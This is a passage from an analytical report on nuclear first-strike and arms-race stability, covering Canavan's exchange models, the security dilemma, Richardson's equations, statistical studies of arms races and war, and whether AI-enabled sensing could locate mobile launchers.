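Analysts measure this incentive with exchange models, which are simplified calculations of a massive nuclear attack and the retaliation that follows. The RAND study *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) used one to compare how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. The study defined first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis.

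*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) gives a compact version of the method. Gregory Canavan, who worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, assumed two sides with identical forces, each with M missiles in silos and m warheads per missile. The attacker aims a fraction f of its warheads at the enemy's missiles and the rest at "value targets", the other things the enemy would hate to lose. The chance that a missile survives one warhead is q.

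```
First strike on value targets:  F  = (1 − f)mM
Retaliation:                    S  = mM·q^(fm)
Cost of striking first:         C1 = (1 − e^(−kS) + L·e^(−kF)) / (1 + L)
Cost of striking second:        C2 = (1 − e^(−kF) + L·e^(−kS)) / (1 + L)
Stability index:                C1 / C2
```

The expression for S follows from the number of warheads the attacker sends at each silo, which is fm (fmM warheads for M silos). A missile survives all of them with probability q^(fm). The attacked side then fires everything it has left at value targets, since Canavan assumes that the attacker's remaining missiles are no longer worth hitting.

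The constant k is roughly 1 divided by the number of value targets. It determines how quickly damage builds up. Early warheads do more damage than later ones. With 1,000 targets, k is 0.001, and 1,000 warheads destroy about 63 per cent of the total value.

Each cost has two parts: the damage the attacker suffers from the retaliation S, and the part of the enemy's value that the attacker's own strike F failed to destroy. L is the weight on the second part. A government with an L of 0 cares only about damage to itself, while one with an L of 1 cares just as much about damaging the enemy. Canavan took the weighted sum from earlier RAND work, and admitted that the two kinds of cost can't strictly be added because they fall on different countries.

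In a worked example, each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each and 1,000 value targets, a missile has a 0.4 chance of surviving one warhead, and L is 0.5. If the attacker aims 70 per cent of its warheads at silos, it has 900 left for value targets, which is F. Each silo receives 2.1 warheads on average, about 15 per cent of the missiles survive, and S is about 438. The attacker then suffers damage of 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.407 of the enemy's value is left standing. Adding half of 0.407 to 0.355 and dividing by 1.5 gives a C1 of about 0.37. The same steps with F and S exchanged give a C2 of about 0.61, and the index is also about 0.61.

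An index of 1 means that who strikes first makes no difference, and lower values mean a stronger incentive to strike first. If peace involves no losses, the index equals Ellsberg's critical risk, so a leader with these forces would have to put the chance of being attacked above 61 per cent before striking first made sense.

In the table below, only the number of warheads on each missile changes, and the effect is very large. With one warhead per missile, the attacker has only 700 warheads for 1,000 silos, so the formula for S no longer applies. Three hundred missiles escape attack and 40 per cent of the other 700 survive, which leaves 580.

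| Warheads per missile | F | S | C1 | C2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 900 | 438 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 600 | 555 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 300 | 580 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.50 |

With three warheads per missile, each warhead the attacker fires at a silo destroys about 1.2 enemy warheads on average. With two per missile, it destroys about one. With one per missile, it destroys only 0.6, so the attacker uses up its own warheads faster than it destroys the enemy's.

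An index of 1.5 is misleading, though, because no sensible attacker would keep aiming 70 per cent of its warheads at silos when the results were so unfavourable to it. When Canavan let the attacker choose the allocation with the lowest cost to itself, the index was about 1 for single-warhead missiles and stayed below 1 for missiles with two warheads.

The index also seems to depend strongly on accuracy, measured as a warhead's chance of destroying a silo. In the three-warhead example, raising this chance from 0.6 to 0.8 in Canavan's equations cuts the retaliation from 438 warheads to about 100 and the index from 0.61 to 0.29. Canavan thought that the chance was probably within this range, but wrote that the index doesn't depend strongly on it there.

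### Basing, numbers and defences

Kent and colleagues found that the types of weapons and how they are based affect first-strike stability more than the number of weapons does. They saw no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. But they warned that cutting those forces would do little to improve stability, and might reduce it, unless the two sides also made the remaining weapons harder to destroy.

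Canavan's equations show why. The table below changes only the forces in the three-warhead example. In the last row, each side has moved half of its 3,000 warheads to submarines that the attacker can't find. The attacker still fires 2.1 warheads at each silo.

| Forces on each side | Warheads left to retaliate (S) | C2 − C1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 silo missiles | 438 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 500 silo missiles | 219 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
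| 100 silo missiles | 44 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 500 silo missiles and 1,500 warheads at sea | 1,719 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Halving the forces raises the index only from 0.61 to 0.67, while moving half of the warheads to sea without scrapping any raises it to 0.94. The second gain depends entirely on the submarines staying hidden. If both sides learned to find and sink them without using nuclear warheads, the index would drop to about 0.21.

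The table also shows how much the choice of measure can affect the result. Some analysts subtract C1 from C2 instead of dividing, and Canavan found that the two methods generally agree. A third method uses only C2. Canavan associates it with the theory of mutual assured destruction and with some Russian analysts, and says that its results differ strongly from those of the other two methods and are sometimes illogical.

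A simpler approach is to count the warheads that would survive a first strike and ask whether they are enough. Paul Chrzanowski of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory did this in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991) for the forces that the United States expected to keep under the first START treaty. He estimated that in a bad case, with American forces not on raised alert and the ICBMs not launched promptly, about 2,500 warheads would still reach their targets. He compared this with a published list of more than 6,000 Soviet installations that the United States might want to hit. By his rough estimate, the 1,500 most important held half of the total value, so 2,500 warheads looked sufficient.

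That conclusion depends on several guesses. Chrzanowski assumed a fleet of 132 B-2 bombers, though he already doubted the United States would build that many. Someone also has to decide how many installations a retaliation must destroy to deter an attack. He thought such studies were more useful for exposing these assumptions than for their conclusions.

Forces of 100 silo missiles on each side score almost as high on the index as the mixed force with submarines, although 44 warheads survive a first strike in the small force and more than 1,700 in the mixed one. The small force scores high because neither side has enough weapons to do much damage to 1,000 targets, whoever strikes first. But that score wouldn't reassure a leader who believed 44 warheads were too few to deter the enemy.

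Small forces are also easier to overtake. Schelling illustrated this with a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, when each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. The required ratio of attacking missiles to targets rises from about 1:1 to 3:1, so when both sides have large forces, neither needs to panic about falling slightly behind. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. But it supports the RAND warning about cuts in vulnerable forces, as long as the number of survivors needed for deterrence stays fixed.

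Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to missile defences and concluded that nationwide defences generally erode first-strike stability when they compete with the other side's offensive missiles. If each side in the example with 1,000 silo missiles apiece could also shoot down 200 warheads, the defences would stop 22 per cent of a first strike on value targets but 46 per cent of the retaliation, and the index would fall from 0.61 to 0.51. Kent and Thaler thought there might be a level of defence that could handle an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country without eroding stability in this way, but the first phase of the defences that the United States was then planning appeared to exceed that level.

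### Who gets the first blow

All these calculations treat one side as the attacker and estimate what it would gain. In a real crisis, the two sides may not know which of them could strike first. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) puts the costs into a game in which chance decides which side gets that opportunity.

Each side has 500 missiles in silos and 250 that the enemy can't destroy. Both then add warheads to their silo missiles. L is 0.6, and Canavan gives peace a cost of 0.38 because a government that wants to damage its enemy is dissatisfied while the enemy is undamaged. Once each silo missile carries more than about 3.5 warheads, striking first has a lower cost than peace. At five warheads, the cost is 0.33 for striking first and 0.74 for striking second.

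A side that was sure of striking first would therefore attack. But if the chances are even, each side can expect a cost of about 0.54, the average of 0.33 and 0.74, which is much worse than peace. Canavan found that neither side has an incentive to start a confrontation when its chance of striking first is between 0.12 and 0.88. In this model, uncertainty about who would strike first deters both sides, and a technology that made one side confident of moving first would remove that uncertainty.

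Leaders in the game can also attack because of a small change in the enemy's costs. If the enemy's cost of striking first drops just below its cost of peace, the enemy would gain very little by attacking, but the other leader would lose a great deal, because that leader's cost would jump to that of striking second. A leader who foresees the attack and can strike first will do so. The leader has to estimate the enemy's costs, however, and Canavan notes that a leader who misjudges them may strike too early.

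### Three nuclear powers

Most exchange models have two sides because they were designed with the Cold War in mind, but China's build-up has led analysts to ask what happens with three. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026) argues that any two of three nuclear peers could together achieve first-strike superiority over the third. The paper, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, concludes that mutual vulnerability can no longer be the basis of American policy.

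The arithmetic partly supports Peters. In the example with 1,000 silo missiles on each side, a single attacker leaves its victim with 438 warheads. If a second attacker sent the same number of warheads at the silos as the first, only about 64 of the victim's warheads would survive. But each attacker would have used 70 per cent of its warheads and would be exposed to the other attacker as well as to the victim's remaining retaliation, so the two would have to trust each other a great deal. The extra warheads would not help against submarines that neither attacker could find, and China's arsenal is still much smaller than the other two.

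In Canavan's game, adding a third, weaker state made little difference to the relationship between two strong ones. But a strong state could deliver a large first strike on the weak one with a small part of its forces, while the weak state could retaliate only slightly even with everything it had. The strong state therefore had an incentive to strike the weak one, which in turn had an incentive to strike before that happened. Both were deterred at intermediate force levels. The incentives were most dangerous when the weak state's arsenal was very small, which suggests that a small nuclear power may become safer by building more weapons, up to a point.

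Powell (2009) gives a more general result in *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of a book on deterrence theory. With M nuclear superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if leaders would strike only when they thought the probability of war exceeded (M − 1)/M, which is one half for two powers and two thirds for three.

A simple argument leads to the same figures. Only one state can strike first. With two states, their chances of going first can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both be above one half. If each leader would strike only when the chance that the other will go first is above one half, at least one of them has no reason to strike. The other leader can work this out and then has no reason to strike either. With three states, each leader faces two others. The three chances of someone else going first can't add up to more than 2, so they can't all be above two thirds.

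A critical risk of 0.6 is therefore high enough to guarantee stability between two powers but not among three. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that anyone will attack. The argument also assumes that the leaders agree about how likely each of them is to strike. Frightened leaders may disagree, and two governments can, for example, each be 70 per cent sure that the other is about to attack.

Pollack thinks that nuclear rivalries are still best modelled as separate pairs, and in 2017 he counted at least five, including India with Pakistan and India with China. But a decision aimed at one rival can affect another. American interceptors fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile would fly towards Russia, and Russian radars would presumably detect them. A country without nuclear weapons can also affect a rivalry. South Korea has been building conventional missiles and sensors to destroy North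 Korean nuclear missiles before launch. Pollack argues that the main effect may be to push the United States towards carrying out the attack itself, in the hope of doing it better.

### What the calculations leave out

The index depends on constants that nobody can measure. For the three-warhead example, it is 0.60 with an L of 0 and 0.61 with an L of 1, so Canavan could reasonably say that the choice makes little difference for such missiles. But this holds only for the ratio of C1 to C2. If peace has the cost that Canavan gave it in 2001, which also depends on L, the critical risk falls from 0.60 when L is 0 to 0.14 when L is 0.5. When L is above about 0.6, the leader would rather attack than live in peace, even with no fear of the enemy. The index therefore barely distinguishes a government that wants to survive from one that wants to destroy its rival.

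The value of k matters just as much. With 1,000 value targets, a retaliation of 438 warheads counts in the model as a loss of about 35 per cent, but many leaders would regard it as the end of their country. If 100 warheads would cause most of the damage that a leader cares about, k is 0.01, and the index for the same forces rises from 0.61 to 0.98. The old disagreement over whether the balance of terror is delicate is therefore largely a disagreement about k, which cannot be settled with an exchange model.

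The equations compare one all-out attack with another, so they leave out limited nuclear use, such as a government firing a single weapon at an airfield to prevent a conventional defeat. Two countries could have an index close to 1 and still have an unstable relationship under Warner's definition of strategic stability.

Paul Davis, also at RAND, argued in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989) that analysts generally give force calculations too much weight. He wrote short stories in which a leader plausibly comes to order a first strike, compared them with psychological research on bad decisions, and sorted the chains of reasoning that led to an attack. In most of these chains, the leader acts out of desperation or fatalism, having concluded that total war is inevitable, that the final escalation has already begun, or that going first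 offers the only chance of survival, however small.

People under stress also reason badly. They ignore unlikely events, exaggerate the merits of the option they already favour and assume the worst of an opponent. They may reject one option because of its worst case and choose another because of its best. These errors can occur even when the advantage of striking first is small. Davis expected some restraint, because political leaders are seldom overawed by technical calculations and their staffs usually slow down rash decisions. His study is a thought exercise, and he says that nobody can test such models against real cases. Exchange models can't be tested that way either, because no country has ever carried out a nuclear first strike against another's nuclear forces.

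Davis also worried about leaders losing control of their forces. Political leaders might delegate part of the decision to military commanders, who could have poorer information and see their job as ensuring the enemy's destruction. Plans to attack the enemy's leaders and command systems add to the danger, since such attacks are much more likely to succeed in a first strike than in retaliation. Canavan's equations assume that every surviving warhead will reach its target, but a submarine cannot retaliate if nobody orders it to fire.

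Relying on better information can create a similar weakness. Chrzanowski suggested that the United States could need fewer warheads if it had up-to-date intelligence about its targets and could redirect its missiles quickly. He added that if retaliation depended on a few sensors and data centres, an enemy would have a new reason to strike first and would target those facilities.

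## Arms-race stability and the security dilemma

Exchange models take each side's existing forces as given, so they don't explain why a country has 1,000 missiles instead of 100 or predict whether its rival will respond by building more. The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why two governments can lack arms-race stability even if both want peace.

### Safety at a rival's expense

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack. They acquire power to be safe, which makes their neighbours less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Nobody ever feels entirely safe, so the competition continues. The historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar predicament in 1951 but thought its cause was psychological.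 *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) explains his view that people know they mean no harm and can't see how their own precautions could frighten anyone.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma as a situation in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right,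 because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

Booth and Wheeler describe the security dilemma as two decisions a government has to make: judging whether a rival is arming for defence or attack, then choosing whether to answer with threats or reassurance. Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that neither side wanted, while misplaced trust can leave a state exposed to coercion. They want to reserve the term "security dilemma" for this predicament, and complain that many writers also use it for the hostility that may result.

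### Offence, defence and four possible worlds

In Jervis's account, two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Between armies, offence has the advantage when taking the enemy's territory is easier than holding one's own. In an arms race, the advantage depends on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend less than a dollar, each response is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the competition dies down.

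The other variable is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and its choice of weapons shows that it isn't planning an attack. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to draw this distinction. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at, but most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker. Even an apparently defensive weapon can support an attack. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

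Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual meanings. A secure second-strike capability works like a strong defence, since it makes attack pointless and both sides can have it at once. The offensive systems are those that might let a state escape retaliation, such as missile defences for cities, very accurate warheads and the means to hunt submarines. Jervis combined the two variables into four worlds:

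| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. Nuclear case: vulnerable missiles with several warheads each, aimed at one another. | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly secure. Most of history. Nuclear case: well-protected missiles with one warhead each. |
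| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Nuclear case: submarines that the enemy can find. | Doubly stable. Nuclear case: submarines that the enemy cannot find. |

Jervis preferred submarines because one side's submarine missiles can't destroy the other side's submarines, so each government can decide how many it needs without counting the other's. He also thought that the submarine missiles of the time were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. American submarine missiles have since become accurate enough to threaten silos, so a submarine force no longer looks purely retaliatory. In his doubly stable world, leaders would also have to dismiss limited nuclear war and care little about having more warheads than the enemy. He warned that superiority would matter if either side believed it did.

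Leaders may also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914 most expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis thought Europe could have been in the doubly stable world then if its governments had understood their own weapons.

According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), wars seem to have been less frequent when offence had more of an advantage, which fits poorly with the theory that such an advantage makes war more likely. European wars before the French Revolution, when defence was dominant, were more common and on average bloodier than those of the unusually peaceful nineteenth century. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage,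 because they can then deter attack while spending little on arms. They do worst at an intermediate balance, and their welfare rises again as offence gains further. These results do not refute Jervis's mechanism, but a shift towards offence is weak evidence on its own that war has become more likely.

### Fear or ambition

The security dilemma is the basis of what Jervis called the spiral model, in which two states that want only to be safe drive each other to arm. In the deterrence model, one state is an aggressor that arms in order to expand, and its rival has to keep up or invite an attack.

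Charles Glaser, a political scientist, argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the dilemma gives the spiral a rational foundation, so the states in it need not be making a mistake. The two models call for different policies. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength and displays of resolve. If the state is merely insecure, the same measures may give it more to fear. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Jervis thinks that their beliefs about the origins of the First World War inclined them to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and they adopted a policy that would have suited an insecure Germany.

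*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models two players who dispute a territory and can each challenge the status quo or leave it alone. If conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage, each player is more likely to challenge when it expects the other to do so, as in the spiral model. If conflict is very destructive, a player who expects a challenge is more likely to back down. Nuclear war is extremely destructive, and secure second-strike forces leave little advantage in going first. Rivals with such forces may therefore be more inclined to challenge each other in the hope that the other will back down than out of fear of being challenged. However, the model is about seizing territory, whereas a government can buy weapons without risking an immediate war.

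### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, described an arms race with two equations that give the rates at which the two sides' levels of arms, x and y, change.

```
dx/dt = ky − ax + g
dy/dt = lx − by + h
```

The coefficient k measures how strongly the first side reacts to the second side's arms, and l measures how strongly the second reacts to the first's. The coefficients a and b represent fatigue and expense, which restrain each side more as its own arsenal grows. The constants g and h represent all motives for arming that don't depend on the other side's forces, such as old grievances and ambitions. They are negative if goodwill outweighs grievance.

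The race settles down if ab is greater than kl, which means that restraint outweighs reaction. Suppose that the two sides are alike, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. If k and l are both 0.9, each side stops building when 0.9x − x + 10 = 0, which gives x = 100. If k and l are both 1.1, the growth rate is 0.1x + 10, which never reaches zero. Starting with no arms, each side would have these levels:

| Time | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.1 |
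|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
| 30 | 95 | 1,909 |

In the early stages the two races are almost indistinguishable, though one will stop and the other won't.

A race that settles can still be wasteful. If neither side reacted to the other, each would stop at 10 units, so 90 of the 100 units each side holds in the stable case exist only because of the rival's arms. One side can also overreact without causing a runaway race, provided the other underreacts. With k at 1.5 and l at 0.5, the two sides settle at 100 and 60.

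When reactions are strong, two friendly governments could race simply because they started with too many weapons. If k and l are 1.1 and both constants are −10, representing goodwill, forces of exactly 100 on each side would stay at that level. Equal forces below 100 would shrink, and equal forces above it would grow without limit.

Richardson's equations can represent both explanations of arms races. The coefficients k and l reflect fear of the rival's forces, while an aggressor has a high constant. An advantage for the defence lowers k and l, since each side can offset the other's build-up with a smaller one. Jervis thought the theory fitted the decades before 1914 well, because defence budgets then reacted sharply to increases on the other side. But the governments in Richardson's model react automatically, without considering what the rival wants or will do next.

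### How a few hostile governments can frighten the rest

Governments that think ahead can still end up in an arms race that few of them wanted. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed this with a model in which two governments simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each scores 0. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses d. A government that builds incurs a cost c, and gains a small amount μ if its rival holds back. The cost includes political and psychological reluctance as well as money, and each government knows only its own c.

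A government with a cost below μ is hostile, meaning it will build regardless of what its rival does. Every other government would prefer that neither side build, but will build if it is sure its rival will.

Suppose that the cost of building, c, is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across governments, d is 120 and μ is 1, so that 1 per cent of governments are hostile. A government does better by building when c is below (1 − p)μ + pd, where p is the chance that the rival builds. With p at 1 per cent, this threshold is about 2.2, so a few governments that aren't hostile will build as a precaution. That raises the chance of facing a builder to 2.2 per cent, so governments with costs of up to about 3.6 will build too. By the tenth step, a quarter of all governments would build, and by the eighteenth all of them would. An arms race is then certain, although 99 per cent of governments would have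 preferred restraint on both sides.

The fear spreads to everyone if F(c)d is at least as large as c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs below c. This condition fails when few governments are nearly hostile. If everyone except the hostile 1 per cent had costs above 10, a 1 per cent risk would persuade nobody else, and the fear need not spread. The spiral also requires doubt on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström found that it can't start if one government's preferences are common knowledge.

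Baliga and Sjöström found a pattern of messages that works even though every government wants its rival to hold back and would say whatever achieves that. The peaceful majority and the few very tough governments all present themselves as doves, while the fairly tough ones in between present themselves as hawks. If both sides sound hawkish, neither builds. If only one does, both build. If both sound dovish, the peaceful governments hold back and the very tough ones build.

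Fairly tough governments are willing to sound hawkish because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. When they identify themselves, they leave a gap between the very tough governments and the peaceful ones, so fear no longer spreads from one group to the next. If hostile governments are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from 1 to almost 0.

A peaceful government will still occasionally trust the wrong rival. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, in a treaty he didn't intend to keep. Baliga and Sjöström think that the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests may have been sincere on both sides. In their theory, talk can help when the problem is doubt about the rival's intentions. It can't prevent false alarms from a bad warning system, and it is little use when governments are deciding whether to attack and striking first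 brings a large advantage. The governments may also ignore each other's messages, and then the arms race goes ahead.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Statistical studies usually compare how often military disputes between states became wars with and without an arms race beforehand. Michael Wallace reported an enormous difference in 1979. Critics objected that nobody could reproduce his measure of arms races, which probably counted some one-sided build-ups, and that he had split the world wars into many separate cases. Paul Diehl's 1983 reanalysis found a much smaller difference, which could easily be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the matter by testing different combinations of the rival measures and samples, including Diehl's measure applied to disputes between major states.

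| | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

A difference as large as Sample's would very rarely arise by chance alone. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals give a similar result, though the measure of build-ups is provisional. Of the 95 confrontations that began during a mutual build-up, 21 per cent led to at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 8 per cent of the others. In these samples, war was two or three times as likely after an arms race, but most arms races were not followed by war.

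This doesn't mean that the arms races caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, urged researchers to test whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostility made states more likely both to arm and to fight. An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Of 200 disputes between bitter enemies, 30 per cent become wars, and of 800 milder disputes, 5 per cent do. Arms races make no difference to these rates, but they precede 80 of the bitter disputes and only 20 of the milder ones. War would then follow 25 of the 100 disputes with an arms race (25 per cent) and 75 of the other 900 (8 per cent), which is almost exactly Sample's result.

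Governments also arm because they expect a war, which makes arming look more dangerous than it is. Even with that bias, research on overall military spending finds no increase in the risk of conflict over the next two or three years, and a lower risk after that. However, military spending covers much more than arms races, and a country can quickly build up one kind of weapon while its total budget stays steady.

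Starting from disputes also creates a possible selection effect, which Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. If a build-up deters a rival so well that no dispute occurs, it never enters the sample. The early studies could therefore detect only arms races that failed to keep the peace. The statistics are also almost entirely about conventional war, so they are relevant to nuclear use mainly because a conventional war could escalate.

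### Rational build-ups and domestic interests

Glaser has argued elsewhere that some build-ups are rational and make a state safer. A state that armed against a greedy rival might otherwise have faced defeat or an earlier war, so an arms race may come before a war without having made it more likely. On this view, the dangerous build-ups are those that go beyond what a state's situation requires. Even a state that faces no aggressor may have good reason to build. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers reduced the incentive to strike first by replacing vulnerable bombers and missiles with better protected ones.

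Glaser's test is hard to apply from outside the government, because it depends on what the government could reasonably have known about its rival. It also assumes that a government chooses weapons for security, but domestic interests may matter more. Jervis noted that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes weapons attractive for their own sake. Baliga and Sjöström mention leaders who build weapons to please an important constituency or for the prestige of leading a nuclear state.

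In Richardson's equations, such interests raise g or h, so a country keeps building even if its rival has stopped. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, they lower the cost of building and make the government more likely to count as hostile. The rival can't easily tell whether a missile was built to keep a factory open or to carry out a first strike, and the missile is equally dangerous either way. Domestic politics can also restrain a build-up, as it did after the First World War, when pressure to cut government spending helped keep defence budgets low.

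### Why there is no index

Analysts can calculate first-strike stability from existing weapons. An index of arms-race stability would have to include a forecast of what each government will build, which depends on its aims.

How many missiles a government adds in response to an enemy buildup depends on its aim. In Canavan's example, two governments each have 1,000 silo missiles with three warheads apiece, and 438 warheads survive a first strike. If the enemy adds 100 missiles and uses all its forces as before, only about 361 survive. A government that wants to restore its 438 surviving warheads needs about 65 more silo missiles, or 77 warheads on submarines that the enemy can't find. A government that insists on equal numbers needs 100 more missiles. One that wants its own first strike to leave the enemy with no more surviving warheads than before needs about 154. Two governments with the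 first aim would soon stop building, while two with the last would race.

These reactions are difficult to estimate from past behaviour because response times vary. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, studied a standard statistical method that relates each side's actions to what both sides did in earlier periods. When the sides take varying amounts of time to respond, a delayed response can look like no response, so the estimated reaction may be too weak or even have the wrong sign. Their examples are armed conflicts and petrol prices, but annual figures on weapons have the same problem, because a government might answer one new weapon within a year and another only after a decade of development. Counting weapons also misses improvements in accuracy or in the ability to find targets, which can threaten a rival as much as extra missiles do.

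Evidence of motive is even harder to find. Acton and Kroenig disagree about whether China has been building missiles because it fears a first strike, and counting silos can't settle the question. Nioutsikos suggests using spending data to find periods when two rivals were both building up, then looking for evidence of why. Historians can do that once archives open, but this is usually decades too late to help a government that has to respond to a build-up now.

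## Whether AI can expose hidden nuclear forces

Most fears about AI and the nuclear balance concern AI's ability to find weapons, because second-strike capability depends largely on launchers and submarines that an attacker can't locate. If AI could find nearly all of them at once, both sides would know that a first strike might leave the victim with too little to retaliate.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made a general version of this argument in a 2017 article on what they called a new era of counterforce. States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them, and Lieber and Press argued that accurate warheads were defeating hardening and better sensors were defeating concealment. AI strengthens the point about sensors because they already collect far more images and signals than people can examine.

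In one of the boldest cases, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines the United States or China in the mid-2030s with a large lead in AI, which it uses to develop satellites, interceptors and guidance systems much more cheaply. It attacks without warning in peacetime, when most of the target's mobile launchers are parked in garrisons at known locations, so it only has to search for the few submarines at sea. Missiles from the attacker's own submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, while the target's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation.

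Pimpale admits that even a good first strike would miss some weapons, so the plan also needs missile defences that could stop them. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. The attacker in Pimpale's scenario has thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space. By late 2026, the forecast's assumptions about software already look cautious, but Pimpale accepts that slow physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up weapons research. The plan also works best when nobody expects a war, because in a crisis, when fear of attack is greatest, the defender would probably have moved its launchers out of their garrisons.

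### Finding and hitting a mobile launcher

To destroy a launcher in the countryside, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, track it, pass its location to a weapon and strike before it moves away. A disarming strike requires doing all this to nearly every launcher at about the same time.

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They checked hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once for only 64 hours in 2021. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they have been expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites for hunting mobile launchers would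 cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could image a given area in useful detail only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Coverage of 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites.

Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 study. But each covers only about a hundredth as much ground, so it would take a hundred of them, costing $0.5 billion to $1 billion, to cover roughly as much ground as one large satellite. Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could provide persistent coverage. The Cipher Brief reports that the US agency that runs spy satellites is already building a constellation of hundreds of satellites of various kinds, with launches planned through 2029. AI can't make a camera see through cloud, though it might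 make satellites cheaper to design.

AI contributes most to identification, because software can search every image from a large satellite constellation. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 300,000 lorries, and a program correctly flags 99 per cent of the launchers but also wrongly flags one lorry in a thousand. It will flag 99 launchers and 300 lorries, so three quarters of its alarms will be false. More images could distinguish the launchers from the lorries, but they take time to collect.

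Tracking a mobile launcher is harder than photographing it. Gaps of tens of minutes in coverage would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen, according to the Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a physicist's research proposal. Some radars detect moving vehicles, but a launcher can evade them by stopping. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI could combine data from satellites, drones and other sources fast enough to track launchers in near-real time. Drones could fill the gaps between satellite passes, but they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and in wartime they have to survive its air defences.

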